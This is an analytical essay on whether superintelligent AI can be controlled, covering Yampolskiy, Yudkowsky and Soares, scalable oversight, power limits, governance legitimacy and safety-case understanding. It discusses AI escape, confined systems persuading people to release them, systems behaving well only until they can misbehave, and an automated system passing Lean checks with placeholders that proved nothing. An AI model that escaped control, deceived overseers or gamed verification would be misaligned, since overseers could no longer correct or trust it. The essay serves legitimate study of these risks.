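In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and argues that people can't both control it and be safe. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over onto the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that she needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes her to the gym because she needs the exercise. Literal obedience is dangerous, and some people give malicious orders, but the more the car decides, the less control the passenger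 has. Yampolskiy concludes, as he did from unpredictability, that completely safe AI is impossible.

He is most persuasive about the stakes. If people could never regain control once they lost it, even a small risk would add up. A system with a 1% chance of escaping each year would have about a 63% chance of escaping within a century.

His car example is less convincing. A taxi driver chooses the route, but the passenger can still tell him to stop, and a passenger with a working brake could leave nearly every decision to the car without giving up control. But she has to notice a problem in time, which is easy if she ends up outside a gym and much harder if the harm is slow or hidden. Yampolskiy also emphasizes that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, though nobody has proved it unsolvable either. He quotes Yudkowsky's warning that anyone who calls safe AI impossible is making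 a claim about every design anyone could ever think of.

Yudkowsky himself thinks that people could solve the problem in principle. In another remark that Yampolskiy quotes, he said he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances if it had 200 years and no penalty for failing, but he expects neither. He and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like present methods. Companies train AI systems without knowing exactly what goals the training produces. Engineers made aeroplanes safe partly by studying crashes, but the first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it.

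This case for restraint depends on the first failure being fatal, or likely enough to be fatal. It doesn't depend on any theorem, and it would hold even if people could patiently study a superintelligence's every thought. Thorstad's objection applies here, since a system might have scruples that stop it from seizing power. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident than the evidence about present systems allows, but someone who put the danger at one in ten could still reasonably support a halt. A halt would be hard to enforce. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that someone could always take a safe system, remove its safeguards and distribute the result, which is a problem for every other position too.

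Researchers on scalable oversight hope to extend human oversight to a superintelligence in stages, with each system helping people check the next. No person would have to judge a superintelligence unaided, and people would have a chance to find faults at each stage while the system was still weak enough to correct. This partly answers the worry about having only one try. But a system that behaves well while it can't get away with misbehaving may behave differently once it can. The helpers might fail too. The economist Joshua Gans, quoted by Yampolskiy, observes that an AI faces its own control problem when it switches on a more powerful one. A trustworthy helper would therefore have good reason to be careful, but it might still be unable to control the more powerful system.

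Narayanan and Kapoor reject step 5 most directly. They think that control depends on limiting a system's power to affect the world, however intelligent it is. A bank can cap how much a trader may bet without following her reasoning, and the cap works equally well if she is a genius. Pérez-Acle's results suggest how to write such limits. A finite record can show that a program published a signed statement before it acted, but not that it will never do anything forbidden, so a rule requiring the statement is much easier to check.

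Limiting a system's power seems the best of the four approaches for systems that people can confine, because it requires so little understanding. But limits make a system less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal to let a confined AI answer only yes or no, so that it has less chance to persuade people to release it. Such an AI could still tell a drug company whether a molecule is worth testing. But a competitor whose AI could explain why, suggest a better molecule and order the ingredients would probably get to market first. Limits work only while the people in charge want to keep them, and a very capable system gives those people many reasons to relax the limits.

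### Did the weaker party build the stronger?

All these positions rely on analogies, because nobody has yet tried to control something much more intelligent than people. One of the most common compares people with other animals. Chimpanzees are strong, but their survival now depends on what people decide. Yampolskiy quotes a version in which people control tigers by being smarter, so people might lose control if something smarter appeared.

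Chimpanzees and tigers didn't help make people, though, so they couldn't choose what people would want, test early versions or keep an off switch. The AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, call it humanity's "one key advantage" that designers decide what goals the system has and how it pursues them. This advantage is limited, because companies shape a model's goals through training and can't directly read which goals it has learned. Someone who breeds guard dogs is in a similar position, which is still much better than the tiger's. She can influence a puppy's temperament but can't dictate it, so she also trains the dog and puts up a fence.

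The comparison between medieval and modern people, which Yampolskiy also quotes, is mainly about knowledge. Medieval people didn't design modern people and never had to contain them. If they had locked a modern engineer in a dungeon, her knowledge of air conditioning wouldn't have helped her escape, but she might soon have become the most powerful person in the kingdom if they had given her a workshop, metal and twenty assistants. The analogy therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor at least as well as it supports Yampolskiy.

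The relationship between citizens and experts is a closer match. Most voters can't follow a central bank's economic models, but their representatives set the bank's target, choose who runs it and can change the law if it does badly. Citizens have therefore designed the job through their representatives, though not the economists who do it. However, the gap in understanding is small. Thousands of other economists can follow the bank's reasoning, and the bankers have to live in the economy they manage.

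Manuel Alfonseca made a similar comparison in Yuan's (2021) report on the containment theorem. He said that an AI as intelligent as a person would be equivalent to a human being, and asked whether a human being can be controlled in all circumstances. The answer is no, but laws, wages and locked doors control most people well enough for a society to function. These controls work partly because no one person can overpower everyone else, but a superintelligence might be able to.

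### Authority without reasons

Controlling a system is partly a matter of who has the right to decide. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines a superintelligence with binding authority over some limited area of public life, and asks whether people could have good reason to accept its decisions. He sets six tests:

- Legitimacy: does it have a right to decide?
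- Accountability: must it answer for what it does?
- Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down?
- Non-domination: can people effectively contest its decisions?
- Subsidiarity: does it decide only what lower levels of government can't?
- Resilience: does the arrangement hold up under stress?

Rost finds deep failures on four of them. He thinks better institutions could deal with the problems of subsidiarity and resilience, but that legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory.

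The philosopher John Rawls argued that political power is legitimate only if those who hold it can justify it with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. If nobody can follow a system's reasons, nobody can accept them, so its power would fail this test. Being right wouldn't make its power legitimate either, just as knowing what her neighbour should eat doesn't entitle a doctor to control his diet.

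The philosopher Joseph Raz offers an easier standard, under which an authority is legitimate if people do better by following it than by relying on their own judgement. A driver can reasonably obey a navigation system without knowing how it works, but only if she can see that it usually gets her to her destination. If a system set a country's pension policy for the next 50 years, most of the people who had to obey it would never find out whether it was right.

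Rost may be too pessimistic about whether people could give reasons for a superintelligence's decisions. People can justify a decision without knowing how a system reached it. If a superintelligence proposed a new route for a water main, engineers could check the cost, the pressure and the soil, and officials could defend the route on those grounds. A decision fails Rawls's test only when it has no justification that people can follow, or when the justification offered isn't what makes the decision a good one.

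Non-domination is harder to preserve. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person isn't free if someone else could interfere with her arbitrarily, even if they never do. On this view, even a perfectly kind superintelligent ruler would dominate people who had no effective way to challenge it. A superintelligence that only gave advice, which people could ignore, would not dominate them. But Rost expects constant pressure to widen such a system's role, because it would by assumption be better at every task than any human institution.

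He also argues that normally independent safeguards would fail together. Journalists may catch a serious central bank mistake that parliament missed. But courts, journalists and parliaments can challenge a decision only if somebody can tell that it was bad, so adding another committee won't help if nobody can.

### Stating what nobody understands

Long before any machine has formal authority, companies and officials have to decide whether to use systems they only partly understand. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose requiring these decision-makers to say how well they understand a system. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, used to be decent evidence that its writers understood the system, because they couldn't have written it otherwise. Now an AI can write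 a convincing safety case that nobody has thought through.

Under their proposal, the decision-maker signs a personal statement about the system, the safety argument, the decision itself and the way people have framed it. For each of these, she must show that she can explain it, reason about it, predict what would happen in new circumstances, challenge it and revise her view. She also keeps a register of what she doesn't understand and says whether it matters.

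Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI to write the software for robots working alongside people. They found that working out what they needed to understand changed the design as well as the paperwork. They also tried it on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, and found that when uncertainty is very high, the case may have to rest on theoretical arguments instead of measurements of a system. Nobody has taken the tests of understanding they designed, so it isn't clear that a decision-maker could pass them, or that passing would lead to better decisions.

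The register seems the most useful part, because an official who had to write "I don't know why it recommends this" above her signature might hesitate, and investigators could find the admission later. The register wouldn't stop a company that was willing to sign anyway.

*Automation Without Understanding* proposes a stronger requirement. When an AI's reasoning has serious consequences, the system would have to put its crucial claims in a form that a computer can check. The essay admits that a valid proof can still start from false premises or answer the wrong question. It also shows why people would still need to understand what the computer was checking. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points on a plane. When one team had an automated system translate the disproof into Lean, the system filled gaps in the mathematics with placeholders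 that Lean accepted but which proved nothing. Only someone who knew what those lines should have meant could see the problem.

The essay warns that there may be fewer such people. It reports that Harvard cut its intake of doctoral students by more than half and that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year. These reductions stem partly from American budget cuts and partly from the idea that nobody needs to train mathematicians if machines can do the mathematics.

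This kind of dependence can weaken human control even if no machine tries to escape. People can overrule a system only if they can recognise a bad recommendation and manage without the system for a while. If a hospital had dismissed everyone who knew how to run its wards without an AI, it could still switch the AI off, but its patients would suffer. The hospital would probably leave the AI running even if the staff had begun to doubt it.
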